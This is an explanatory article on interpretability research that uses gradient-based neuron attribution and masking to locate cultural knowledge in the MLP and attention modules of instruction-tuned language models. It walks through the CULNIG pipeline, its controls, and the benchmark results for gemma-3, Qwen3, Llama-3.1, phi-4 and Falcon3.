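# Cultural knowledge in the MLP and attention modules of instruction-tuned language models: the evidence from neuron masking

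## The question and the parts of a transformer it concerns

Large language models answer questions about everyday life in many countries without looking anything up. For example, BLEnD, a benchmark of everyday cultural knowledge covering 16 countries and regions, includes the question "What is a common snack for preschool kids in the UK?", with the options cookie, egg, fruit and jelly. The wording gives no hint of the right option, so a model that does well on many such questions must rely on what it learned in training. That knowledge is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two kinds of module with their own weights. The MLP (or feed-forward) module processes each position in the text separately, and the attention module carries information between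 positions. The question is which of the two the answer comes from.

Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025) studied this question in instruction-tuned models in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*. After a model has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in ordinary text, developers can train it further on requests paired with good responses, which is called instruction tuning. An instruction-tuned model is likely to answer the snack question with a letter, while an untuned model might continue with more quiz questions. In gemma-3-12b-it, Yamamoto and colleagues found that switching off the MLP neurons that contribute most to cultural questions sharply lowered accuracy on cultural benchmarks without affecting performance on two control tasks. Switching off the corresponding attention neurons had a smaller effect overall.

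"Cultural knowledge" has a fairly narrow meaning here. In *BLEnD*, Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) normally put each question to five people from the country concerned and used the most common answer as the correct option. The wrong options are answers that people in other countries gave to the same question, with at most one from any country. Agreement was moderate, with the top answer getting an average of 3.16 votes out of five. For the question about which street food people in the UK like, kebabs, burgers, and fish and chips got two votes each. The multiple-choice set leaves out questions on which every answer got a single vote. A model therefore scores well by linking a country to the habit that a handful of its people named most often and distinguishing that habit from those of other countries.

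### The residual stream

A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Write $h_i^{(l)}$ for the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$. Each layer updates it by addition:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + f_i^{(l)}$$

Here $a_i^{(l)}$ is the output of the attention module, which depends on the vectors at position $i$ and at earlier positions. The MLP output $f_i^{(l)}$ depends only on the vector at position $i$, after the attention module has added its output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's starting vector and all the module outputs added so far, so what one module adds stays there unless a later module cancels it.

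Unrolling the equation over all $L$ layers gives

$$h_i^{(L)} = h_i^{(0)} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \left( a_i^{(l)} + f_i^{(l)} \right)$$

The model multiplies the last position's final vector by an output matrix to get one score for each token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities. Leaving aside some rescaling, the score for the letter "C" is thus a sum with one term from each attention module and one from each MLP module.

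Adding up the two sets of terms does not settle the question, because a module's own term measures only its direct contribution and leaves out its effect through later modules. For example, an attention module in layer 5 might add nothing that directly favours "C" and still determine what an MLP module in layer 20 adds.

### The MLP module as a sum of value vectors

Recent models mostly use a gated MLP. In the notation of *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts* (2024), it computes

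$$\text{FFN}(x) = \left( xW^U \odot \text{SiLU}(xW^G) \right) W^D$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. SiLU is a function that passes large positive numbers almost unchanged and squashes strongly negative ones to nearly zero. The three matrices are the up, gate and down projections. The same computation looks like this neuron by neuron:

$$f = \sum_{k=1}^{N} \text{SiLU}(g_k) \, u_k \, v_k$$

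The gate neuron $g_k$ and the up neuron $u_k$ are single numbers that the module computes from the input $x$. The value vector $v_k$ is a row of $W^D$, so it is the same for every prompt, and only the amount the module adds varies. If $g_k$ is zero, the module adds none of $v_k$, whatever the value of $u_k$. Yamamoto and colleagues count only gate neurons as MLP neurons because each gate neuron shares a value vector with an up neuron and determines whether the module adds that vector.

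A sum like this resembles a look-up table with soft matching. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) argued in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* that MLP modules work in this way. They studied the older, ungated kind of module, which multiplies each value vector $v_k$ by a single number, $\text{ReLU}(x \cdot k_k)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. They interpreted $k_k$ as a key that matches some pattern in the text so far, and $v_k$ as a value that raises the scores of tokens likely to come next.

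To test the claim about keys, Geva and colleagues took a 16-layer model, drew ten keys at random from each layer, and retrieved the 25 training passages that activated each key most strongly. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns in each key's passages and found at least one for every key. The passages for one key in layer 1 all ended with the word "substitutes", while those for a key in layer 16 were about television shows. Superficial patterns dominated in layers 1 to 9 and patterns of meaning in layers 10 to 16.

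The evidence about values is weaker. Geva and colleagues checked how often a value vector's top-scoring token was the next token in the passage that best matched its key. In the upper layers the rate rose to 3.5%, against 0.0004% for a random token, but in layers 1 to 10 it was close to zero. A typical input also activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 memories. In at least about 68% of cases, a layer's top-scoring token was not the top-scoring token of any single memory in it. If an MLP module holds the fact about British snacks, it probably does so as a pattern across many neurons rather than in a single one.

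An ungated module like that model's can only add value vectors, because ReLU never gives a negative number. In a current model's gated module, an up neuron can be negative, so the module can also subtract a value vector. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still introduces knowledge retrieval as one interpretation of the feed-forward layer. The key-value algebra alone also doesn't distinguish MLP modules from attention modules. According to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022), one can rewrite any linear layer trained by gradient descent, the standard training method, as a key-value system over its training examples, and attention modules contain such layers.

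### The attention module and its neurons

An attention module consists of several heads that work in parallel and add their outputs together. For every position, a head computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. (These keys and values are distinct from those in the memory reading of the MLP, though the analogy explains the shared names.) The head's output at position $i$ is

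$$W_O \sum_{p \le i} \alpha_{i,p} \, v_p, \qquad \alpha_{i,p} = \text{softmax}_p(q_i \cdot k_p)$$

The attention weights $\alpha_{i,p}$ are positive and sum to one, and they are large where the query at position $i$ matches the key at position $p$. At the last position of the snack prompt, for example, a head could put most of its weight on "UK" and copy information about that token forward. Elhage and colleagues describe this movement of information as the fundamental action of a head and point out that it has two separable parts. Queries and keys determine which positions the information comes from, and values, together with the output matrix $W_O$, determine what information is moved.

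An attention neuron here is one entry of a query, key or value vector. Setting a query or key neuron to zero changes where a head takes information from, while zeroing a value neuron removes part of what the head passes on.

Many models save memory through grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. With groups of size $g$,

$$\text{number of key-value heads} = \frac{\text{number of query heads}}{g}$$

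The group size $g$ can be calculated from the neuron counts that Yamamoto and colleagues report. Gemma-3-12b-it has 196,608 query neurons, 98,304 key neurons and 98,304 value neurons, so each key-value head serves two query heads. Qwen3-14B has 204,800 query neurons and 40,960 key neurons, so its group size is five, and zeroing one key neuron affects five heads. The MLP modules have far more candidate neurons. Gemma-3-12b-it has 737,280 gate neurons, about 65% of its candidates, and gate neurons make up about 82% of the candidates in Falcon3-10B-Instruct. Masking a neuron means setting it to zero while the model runs. Masking the same percentage of each kind therefore switches off many more MLP neurons than attention neurons.

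### Recalling a fact and reading it off the prompt

The snack question requires out-of-context knowledge, which the prompt does not supply. An item from CountryRC, a reading test that Yamamoto and colleagues built as a control, requires in-context processing instead. Matthew applies for internships in two countries, only the company in one of them responds, and he works there over the summer. The question is which country he went to. The item names countries, as BLEnD does, but a reader who knew nothing about either place could answer it.

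A cultural benchmark tests reading as well as recall, and how much of each depends on the prompt rather than the subject matter. *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (2025) includes two versions of a BLEnD question about the most popular fruit in the UK. One is the bare question. The other adds retrieved passages that may contain the answer, and tells the model to use its background knowledge if they don't help. If a passage does contain the answer, the model can read it there instead of recalling it. Even the bare question requires some in-context work, since the model has to register that the country is the UK, compare four options and return a letter in the requested format.

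Yamamoto and colleagues test the hypothesis that MLP modules mainly supply out-of-context knowledge and attention modules mainly handle in-context processing. They present their masking result as support for this hypothesis, in line with earlier studies of ordinary facts. Some of those studies used causal tracing, which restores parts of a disrupted model's internal state to see which of them bring back the right answer.

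The part of this hypothesis about attention follows from the transformer's design. An MLP module works on one position at a time, so it cannot by itself combine "Matthew" in one sentence with a country in another. Only attention can do that, so in-context processing depends on it. The part about MLP modules is less certain, because nothing in the design requires recall to happen there. Elhage and colleagues studied small transformers with no MLP modules and found that a single attention layer can learn associations of the form "if A came earlier and the current token is B, then C is more likely". An attention head could in principle store a link between "UK", "snack" and some food this way. The matrices at the two ends of the model can even learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack" without either kind of module. Whether large models store cultural facts mainly in their MLP modules is therefore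 an empirical question.

### What "sits in" can mean

To say that knowledge "sits in" certain weights could mean any of these:

1. *Storage.* The weights encode the fact. If the value vectors of an MLP module carry the link between the UK and a snack, the fact is in that module in the fullest sense.
2. *Need.* The model can't produce the answer without those weights, whatever they contribute. Weights that turn a chosen food into the letter "C" would qualify, although they contain nothing about Britain.
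3. *Triggering.* The weights set off recall from somewhere else. An attention head might carry "UK" to the last position, where an MLP module in a later layer responds by adding the snack.

Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, observed triggering when they traced six types of simple knowledge, including capitals, languages and colours, in GPT2-large and Llama-7B. They distinguish "value neurons", which directly raise the probability of the right answer, from "query neurons", which activate the value neurons and need not contain any information about the answer. (These are not the query neurons of an attention head.) They found value neurons in the deep layers of both attention and MLP modules, and concluded that both kinds of module can store knowledge. They also found that MLP neurons in shallow and middle layers activated attention neurons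 in higher layers, which in turn activated MLP neurons in deep layers. Intervening on 300 value neurons or 1,000 query neurons substantially changed the model's predictions.

Observing that a neuron is active when a prompt mentions the UK establishes none of the three, since the activity could be a by-product that the model never uses. Interventions give stronger evidence. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a pattern of activity in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that tracked mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers forced that pattern to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge, which a passive by-product would not have caused. Masking does the opposite by setting neurons to zero. If accuracy then falls on the snack question and others like it, the model's correct answers depended on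 those neurons, but the neurons could have either stored the facts or triggered their recall from other weights.

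## How the neurons to be masked are chosen

Gemma-3-12b-it has 1,130,496 candidate neurons in its MLP and attention modules. The direct way to find those that matter for cultural questions would be to zero each one in turn and measure how far the probability of the right answer falls. That would take more than a million runs of the model for every question. Yamamoto and colleagues estimate all the falls from a single run instead. They built the estimate into a pipeline called CULNIG, short for Culture Neuron Identification Pipeline with Gradient-based Scoring, which works as follows:

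1. Score every neuron on multiple-choice questions from BLEnD.
2. Subtract the neuron's score on the same items with the question removed.
3. Keep the top-ranked neurons.
4. Drop any that also rank near the top on CountryRC, the reading task about country names.

Scoring the neurons of one model took up to four hours on an H100 GPU (two GPUs for the largest model).

### The score for one neuron

Take one neuron at one token position, and write $P(u)$ for the probability of the right answer when the neuron has the value $u$. If its actual value is $\bar{u}$, zeroing it lowers the probability by $P(\bar{u}) - P(0)$. A first-order Taylor expansion replaces the curve $P$ with its tangent at $\bar{u}$:

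$$P(u) \approx P(\bar{u}) + P'(\bar{u})\,(u - \bar{u})$$

Setting $u = 0$ and rearranging gives

$$s = \bar{u}\,P'(\bar{u}) \approx P(\bar{u}) - P(0)$$

This product of activation and gradient is the attribution score. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives $P'(\bar{u})$ for every neuron at once. For example, a neuron with a value of 2 and a gradient of 0.03 scores 0.06, so zeroing it should lower the probability of the right answer by about six percentage points. A neuron with a value of −2 and a gradient of −0.03 gets the same score. The score therefore works for attention modules, where query, key and value neurons can be negative or positive, as well as for MLP modules. Other researchers have looked for culture neurons by counting only how often a neuron is positive, which misses the effect of negative values.

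The tangent gives a good estimate only where the curve is nearly straight. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 50% with the neuron at zero and 95% with the neuron at its actual value, and that the probability follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve in between. Zeroing the neuron lowers the probability by 0.45, but the score is only about 0.14 because the curve is almost flat at 95%.

An older version of the score avoids this problem. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons behind single facts in BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks. A typical prompt was "The capital of Ireland is ___". They added up the gradient along the whole path from zero to the actual value, in $m = 20$ steps:

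$$\text{Attr} = \bar{u} \int_0^1 P'(\alpha \bar{u})\, d\alpha \approx \frac{\bar{u}}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} P'\!\left(\tfrac{k}{m}\bar{u}\right)$$

This method is called integrated gradients. For a single neuron, the integral equals $P(\bar{u}) - P(0)$ exactly, and in the example above 20 steps would give about 0.44. Yamamoto and colleagues use $m = 1$, which reduces the sum to $\bar{u}\,P'(\bar{u})$ and makes the score faster to compute but less accurate.

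Dai and colleagues found about four knowledge neurons per fact. Zeroing them lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, while zeroing neurons picked for high activation lowered it by 1.5%. So gradients were a better guide than activation alone to which neurons affect the answer. However, they scored only MLP neurons, because they hypothesized that facts are stored there, so their search could not have found a fact stored in an attention module. They also scored neurons only at the position of the blank.

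Yamamoto and colleagues took their score from Yang, Kang and colleagues (2024), who used it to find and prune neurons behind social bias in instruction-following models. Research on bias still uses both versions of the score. *Fairness Evaluation and Inference Level Mitigation in LLMs* (2025) gives activation times gradient as an example of its score for each token, and *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses integrated gradients.

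### From token positions to a ranking

A neuron has a separate value, and so a separate score, at every position in the prompt. The pipeline keeps the highest:

$$s(x, y) = \max_i s_i(x, y)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the right answer and $i$ is the position. A neuron that contributes to the answer only at the token "UK" therefore gets its full score, however long the rest of the prompt is.

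Yamamoto and colleagues compared the maximum with two alternatives in gemma-3-12b-it: the mean over positions, and a weight-based score that multiplies the row of weights $w$ producing the neuron by the gradient of $P$ with respect to those weights. Each method masks about 8,100 neurons. The unmasked model gets 64.2% on the BLEnD test questions. Accuracy falls to 37.9% when the neurons are chosen by the maximum, compared with 59.5% for the mean and 56.5% for the weight-based score. The maximum selects mainly from shallow to middle MLP layers, and the other two from very shallow and very deep ones. The maximum also separates the neurons better, with 729 of them scoring at least 2.5 standard deviations above average, compared with six for the mean and 15 for the weight-based score. Yamamoto and colleagues suspect that many tokens carry no cultural content, so counting all of them obscures the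 few that do.

This result is awkward for the Taylor argument. If $x_i$ is the module's input at position $i$, the neuron's value there is $n_i = w \cdot x_i$, and the chain rule gives

$$w \cdot \frac{\partial P}{\partial w} = \sum_i n_i \frac{\partial P}{\partial n_i}$$

The weight-based score is thus the sum of the position scores. It differs from the mean only in giving longer prompts more weight, which explains why the two perform about equally badly. Masking zeroes a neuron at every position, and the sum is the first-order estimate of that effect. Yet the sum and the mean, the scores closest to the derivation, did much worse than the maximum. The maximum ignores any harm a neuron does at other positions, so a neuron that scores 0.06 at one position and −0.06 at another ranks as high as one that scores 0.06 and zero. The best argument for the maximum is that masking the neurons it selects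 has a large effect.

The pipeline then adds up each neuron's scores over a dataset $D$, weighting each question by the probability that the model gives to the right answer:

$$S(D) = \sum_{q} P(y_q \mid x_q)\; s(x_q, y_q)$$

Yamamoto and colleagues reason that questions the model answers confidently are more useful for locating its knowledge. If the model doesn't know what British preschoolers eat, no neuron can be supplying the answer.

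Despite this weighting, the ranking mostly reflects questions that the model gets right with some doubt, because the gradient shrinks as the probability of the right option, $P$, approaches 100%. If a neuron always raises the right option's score by the same amount before the model converts scores into probabilities, its gradient is proportional to $P(1-P)$. Weighting by $P$ makes the neuron's score proportional to $P^2(1-P)$, which peaks at $P = 2/3$. A question that the model answers with 67% probability therefore counts about 15 times as much as one that it answers with 99%.

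### The questions from BLEnD

BLEnD uses the same questions for every country. Myung and colleagues had native annotators from each country or region write questions about daily life, removed those that could apply to only one place, and turned the rest into 500 templates with a slot for the country's name. The British and Iranian versions of a question therefore differ only in the country's name and the answer options.

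The templates fall into six categories. Yamamoto and colleagues use three categories to select neurons (food, work-life and sport, 261 templates) and the other three to test the effect of masking (education, family and holidays, 239 templates). Myung and colleagues had found that models did worse on food and holidays than on work-life and education in short-answer tests, so each group contains a harder and an easier category.

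The number of multiple-choice items per question varies widely because, as *CORAL* (2026) points out, the set contains every possible combination of options. Myung and colleagues count 2,135 holiday items among the 3,699 about Iran, but only 92 holiday templates among the 500. Since the pipeline adds up scores over items, a few questions with many versions could dominate the ranking. Yamamoto and colleagues therefore sample at most five items per question, which leaves 12,701 for selection and 10,331 for testing.

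The wrong options are another source of noise, because some may also be true of the country in question; many British preschoolers, for example, eat both cookies and fruit. In BLEnD, a neuron gets credit only for raising the probability of the most common answer, not an equally defensible one. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (2026), a competition with the same four-option format, had annotators check that the designated answer was the only correct one.

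Splitting by category guards against selecting neurons that matter only for particular foods or sports. But both halves use the same countries, the same kind of options and the same instruction to reply with a letter, so neurons that help with the format could still be selected. The two control datasets address this problem.

### The version without the question

The first control keeps the options and the instruction but deletes the question. For the snack item, the prompt contains only the instruction to choose a letter and return it in a set format, followed by the four foods. A neuron that helps produce a letter should score about equally with and without the question, so subtracting the control score from the original leaves it with a low score.

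*Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts* adapted Dai and colleagues' method to multiple-choice questions in Llama-2-7B and found high-scoring neurons that recurred across unrelated questions. Some of them promoted option letters such as "A" and "B", or words such as "and" and "the". Excluding the recurring neurons made suppression more specific to the intended questions. The ratio of its effect on those questions to its effect on unrelated ones rose from 1.8 to 5.6 for school subjects and from 8.5 to 36.0 for questions in different languages.

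Yamamoto and colleagues tested the control by leaving it out in gemma-3-12b-it. Masking then had nearly the same effect on BLEnD, where accuracy fell to 39.7% instead of 37.9%, but it lowered accuracy more on other benchmarks. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, fell from 79.7% to 70.1%, compared with 75.1% when the pipeline included the control. On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, it fell from 75.4% to 67.5%, compared with 72.8%. Masking did this extra damage even though the pipeline selected fewer neurons without the control (6,494 instead of 8,087), so the subtraction works as intended, at least in this model.

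However, the control prompt contains no question, so the subtraction can't reduce the scores of neurons that help the model read questions, such as those that link a question to its options or detect which country it concerns.

### CountryRC

The second control partly closes that gap. Every BLEnD question names a country, so a neuron could score well just by responding to the name. Yamamoto and colleagues had ChatGPT write 50 short reading problems in which the answer is always a country mentioned in the passage, and told it that the problems must not require cultural understanding. The problem about Matthew's internship is one of them. Thirty passages mention one country, and the other 20 mention a second as a distraction. The country names are placeholders, so the same 50 problems work for every country. Each problem has four countries as options. The researchers use half of the problems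 to select neurons and half for testing.

Here the pipeline excludes any neuron in the top 1% on CountryRC, whatever its score on BLEnD, instead of subtracting scores. This could exclude a neuron that carries "UK" from the question to the last position, even if the model can't recall the snack without it.

The effect of the filter varies greatly between models. The first column of the table below is calculated from each model's neuron totals and the selection thresholds, and the last two columns give accuracy on the CountryRC test problems after masking. Before masking, every model scored 100%.

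| Model | Neurons before filter | Removed by filter | Accuracy without filter | Accuracy with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-12b-it | 8,159 | 72 | 99.75% | 100% |
| gemma-3-27b-it | 14,348 | 75 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7,537 | 197 | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4,981 | 713 | 0% | 96% |
| phi-4 | 7,782 | 335 | 0.13% | 100% |
| Falcon3-10B-Instruct | 9,626 | 344 | 98.25% | 99.62% |

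Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and phi-4 fail completely without the filter, but read almost perfectly when it spares 713 neurons in Llama and 335 in phi-4. The failures also suggest that these neurons do more than respond to country names. A model that had only lost track of the country could still guess among the four options and be right about a quarter of the time, so a score of 0% probably means that the model had stopped giving usable answers.

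Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was also the most fragile model in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*. Suppressing its bias neurons lowered its score on a set of general benchmark questions by 10.29 points, compared with 4.41 for gemma-3-4b-it and 1.51 for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. So in some models, neurons that score highly for one purpose also support many other functions, and without good controls, researchers would mistake general damage for a specific loss.

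In gemma-3-12b-it, the CountryRC filter has little effect. It removes 72 of the 8,159 neurons, slightly fewer than the 82 or so that would be lost from this set if 1% of all neurons were removed at random. The effect is small partly because the first control, the subtraction, already excludes many of the neurons the filter would remove. When Yamamoto and colleagues left out the subtraction, the filter removed about 1,665 neurons.

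Neurons can also respond to surface cues other than country names. Zou, Jiao and Hu argue in *Deciphering Cultural Representations in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* that individual neurons often mix abstract cultural knowledge with responses to particular words. A neuron that responds to "preschool" or "snack" would pass the CountryRC filter, because the reading problems contain nothing that activates it. High accuracy on the CountryRC test problems after masking is also partly a result of the selection method, since the pipeline does not mask the neurons that matter most for that task. CommonsenseQA and QNLI are more independent checks because neither is used to calculate the scores.

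### Thresholds and neuron counts

The pipeline ranks MLP and attention neurons separately and takes a larger share of the MLP neurons. For gemma-3-12b-it the sum is

$$0.01 \times 737{,}280 + 0.002 \times 393{,}216 \approx 7{,}373 + 786 = 8{,}159$$

After the CountryRC filter, 8,087 neurons remain, about 0.7% of all candidates, and these are the model's culture-general neurons. To find culture-specific neurons, the pipeline repeats the steps with one country's questions and adds a further filter. More than nine in ten of the neurons that go into the CountryRC filter are MLP neurons because of the thresholds. Yamamoto and colleagues set these thresholds after masking growing shares of MLP and attention neurons in gemma-3-12b-it and checking the benchmark results, so the thresholds are not independent of the finding they help to produce.

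They also tested higher thresholds. Taking 2% of the MLP neurons instead of 1% nearly doubles the number masked, to 15,426. Accuracy falls by only another 1.5 points on BLEnD, but by another 3.1 on CommonsenseQA. Tripling the attention share to 0.6% adds about 1,600 neurons and lowers BLEnD accuracy by 0.4 points. In this model, at least, the neurons just below the original cut-offs do little that is specific to culture.

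The choice of questions matters more. Yamamoto and colleagues repeated the selection with NormAd, a benchmark in which the model judges whether someone's behaviour in a short scene fits the social norms of a given country. This selected 7,989 neurons, of which 1,347 were among the 8,087 selected with BLEnD. The overlap is far greater than chance, since two random selections of this size would share fewer than 100 neurons. Still, about five-sixths of the culture-general neurons selected with BLEnD were not selected with NormAd.

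The shared neurons have a large effect for their number. Masking only those 1,347 lowers BLEnD accuracy by 9.0 points, while masking the other 6,740 lowers it by 12.8. Masking both groups lowers it by 26.3 points, more than the sum of the separate losses. The model can apparently make up for some of the loss of one group while the other is still active. The attribution score doesn't capture this, because it estimates the effect of zeroing one neuron while all the others stay on.

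## What masking did to cultural benchmarks and control tasks

The pipeline picks neurons by their scores on BLEnD questions about food, work-life and sport. If those neurons support cultural knowledge in general, masking them should also lower accuracy on other cultural topics and other kinds of tests, but do little harm to non-cultural tasks. Yamamoto and colleagues checked this with the three remaining BLEnD categories, three other cultural benchmarks, and control tasks.

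### The other benchmarks

CulturalBench is the benchmark closest to BLEnD. It has about 1,230 questions covering 45 countries. In the version that Yamamoto and colleagues use, the model picks one of four options, so chance accuracy is 25%.

NormAd, the test of social norms, has about 2,630 short stories and covers 75 countries. The model chooses from three answers, so guessing gets 33.3%. The prompts are a little odd for a test of knowledge. One tells the model not to use outside knowledge, although it can't judge the behaviour in a story without knowing the country's norms.

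WorldValuesBench uses questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and attitudes. The prompt tells the model to answer as a person from a given country, and the model replies with a number on the survey's scale. One of the questions is whether the respondent believes in God. The score measures how close the model's answer $p$ comes to $a$, the most common answer among respondents from that country:

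$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{|a - p|}{d_{\max}}$$

Here $d_{\max}$ is the distance from $a$ to the farthest answer on the scale. If the most common answer is 8 on a scale from 1 to 10, then $d_{\max}$ is 7 and an answer of 5 scores 57%. With so much partial credit, random answers average 49.85%. The unmasked models score 58% to 65%, so masking can lower their scores by only about 8 to 15 points before they reach the random average.

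The controls besides CountryRC are CommonsenseQA, QNLI and MRPC. Guessing gets 20% on CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, and 50% on QNLI and MRPC, which have two. CommonsenseQA depends on general knowledge that the prompt doesn't supply, so a fall there would suggest that masking had damaged recall in general. In MRPC the model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. Everything it needs for MRPC and QNLI is in the prompt, so a fall on either would suggest that masking had damaged reading comprehension.

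Small differences in the wording of an instruction can change a model's accuracy, so Yamamoto and colleagues used four wordings for every benchmark except BLEnD, which has its own instructions.

### Masking MLP and attention neurons separately

The direct comparison of MLP and attention modules comes from one model, gemma-3-12b-it. Yamamoto and colleagues ranked its MLP and attention neurons separately, then masked a growing share from the top of one ranking or the other. They never masked the neurons in the top 1% on CountryRC. They published the results as curves, without exact values.

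Masking MLP neurons sharply lowered accuracy on the cultural benchmarks. Accuracy fell moderately on CommonsenseQA and stayed level on QNLI and MRPC. Once the share of masked neurons passed 1%, accuracy on BLEnD and CulturalBench declined only gradually, at about the same rate as on CommonsenseQA and QNLI.

Masking attention neurons had a smaller effect overall, but it lowered scores on QNLI as well as on the cultural benchmarks. When more than 0.2% were masked, scores on the cultural benchmarks fell about as steeply as those on QNLI and CommonsenseQA. These changes in slope are why the thresholds are 1% for MLP neurons and 0.2% for attention neurons.

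The two masks differed in both the amount and the kind of damage they did. The MLP mask lowered scores on tasks that require recall, most of all on cultural ones, but not on tasks that only require reading. The attention mask lowered scores somewhat on both kinds of task.

Yamamoto and colleagues attribute the drops on the control tasks to cultural content in the questions. CommonsenseQA includes items such as "What island country is ferret popular?", to which the answer is Great Britain. QNLI can be solved from the prompt alone, but some of its questions are about particular places, such as "What is the first major city in the stream of the Rhine?" Knowing about the Rhine might help a model recognise a sentence that answers the question. On this view, the attention mask lowered QNLI scores because it removed cultural knowledge, and attention modules do contain some culture neurons.

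They did not test the two explanations separately. They could have sorted the questions by whether they have cultural content and checked which ones the masked model got wrong.

The explanation for CommonsenseQA has some independent support. *Susu Box or Piggy Bank* (2024), a comparison of everyday knowledge in Ghana and the United States, drew 77 questions from CommonsenseQA and 123 from two similar benchmarks. In all three, the answer that counts as correct may depend on the reader's culture. It is therefore plausible that a model with less cultural knowledge would do worse on CommonsenseQA, but cultural questions may not account for the whole fall, because MLP neurons that help with them could also help with general knowledge.

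The explanation for QNLI, that the attention mask lowered the score by removing cultural knowledge, is weaker. Judging by the cultural benchmarks, the MLP mask removed far more cultural knowledge, so it should have lowered QNLI more, but QNLI stayed level. It seems more likely that some of the masked attention neurons help the model relate a question to a sentence, whatever the subject. If so, a loss of reading ability could also account for part of the attention mask's effect on the cultural benchmarks.

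### Masking both kinds together in gemma-3-12b-it

Yamamoto and colleagues then masked all the culture-general neurons, MLP and attention together. For comparison, they masked ten random sets of the same size. The results for gemma-3-12b-it, with 8,087 neurons masked, were as follows:

| Benchmark | Guessing | Unmasked | Culture-general neurons masked | Random neurons masked (standard deviation) |
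|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEnD (test categories) | 25.0% | 64.2% | 37.9% | 63.6% (0.5) |
| CulturalBench | 25.0% | 78.1% | 62.0% | 77.3% (0.3) |
| NormAd | 33.3% | 58.5% | 52.0% | 57.6% (0.6) |
| WorldValuesBench | 49.9% | 64.1% | 58.5% | 64.0% (0.6) |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.0% | 79.7% | 75.1% | 79.2% (0.6) |
| QNLI | 50.0% | 75.4% | 72.8% | 75.5% (4.8) |
| MRPC | 50.0% | 78.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% (0.5) |

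Falls in percentage points are hard to compare across these tests, because the guessing rates differ. A fall of 15 points would remove less than a third of what a model with 75% on BLEnD can do beyond guessing, but 60% of what a model with the same score on QNLI can do. A fairer measure is the share of above-chance accuracy lost. If $A_0$ is the original accuracy, $A_m$ the accuracy after masking and $c$ the guessing rate, it is

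$$\text{share lost} = \frac{A_0 - A_m}{A_0 - c}$$

For BLEnD this gives

$$\frac{64.22 - 37.93}{64.22 - 25} = \frac{26.29}{39.22} \approx 67\%$$

The same calculation gives drops of 30% for CulturalBench, 26% for NormAd and 39% for WorldValuesBench, compared with 8% for CommonsenseQA and 10% for QNLI. The MRPC score rose slightly.

The losses on the two control tasks are about the same size, but only the CommonsenseQA loss is clearly larger than chance variation. On QNLI, scores with random sets of neurons masked had a standard deviation of 4.8 points, so a fall of 2.6 points could easily happen whichever neurons were masked. On CommonsenseQA, the standard deviation was 0.6 points, and the model with masked culture-general neurons scored 4.1 points below the random average. Masking these neurons therefore removes some general knowledge, or some cultural knowledge that CommonsenseQA requires.

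CulturalBench is a better benchmark than BLEnD for judging how specific the damage is, because BLEnD's test questions share their format with the ones used to select the neurons. Comparing CulturalBench with CommonsenseQA is fairer, since both are multiple-choice tests that depend on recall and the pipeline used neither for selection. The masked model lost 30% of its above-chance accuracy on CulturalBench and 8% on CommonsenseQA, about a fourfold difference. This is still a large gap, but much smaller than the one between BLEnD and CommonsenseQA.

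The neurons selected with NormAd also help test the role of format, because NormAd's questions are about judging behaviour rather than about foods or customs. Masking those neurons lowered BLEnD accuracy from 64.2% to 47.4% and CulturalBench accuracy from 78.1% to 68.4%, losses of 43% and 18% of the above-chance accuracy. The loss on CommonsenseQA was only 3%. Neurons that only helped the model with BLEnD's format would not produce this pattern, so at least some of the selected neurons serve a function common to several cultural tasks.

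### The other five models

The same calculation gives the share of above-chance accuracy lost for all six models. A minus sign means the score rose.

| Model | BLEnD | CulturalBench | NormAd | WorldValuesBench | CommonsenseQA | QNLI | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-12b-it | 67% | 30% | 26% | 39% | 8% | 10% | −2% |
| gemma-3-27b-it | 59% | 21% | 25% | 24% | 3% | 1% | −2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74% | 38% | 33% | 29% | 11% | −23% | 4% |
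| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 80% | 74% | 70% | 87% | 44% | 109% | 19% |
| phi-4 | 74% | 39% | 30% | −10% | 16% | 8% | 5% |
| Falcon3-10B-Instruct | 68% | 32% | 30% | −14% | 13% | 17% | 1% |

Every model lost more than half of its above-chance accuracy on BLEnD, and every model lost a larger share on CulturalBench than on CommonsenseQA. The share lost on CulturalBench ranged from 1.7 times the share lost on CommonsenseQA in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to about eight times in gemma-3-27b-it.

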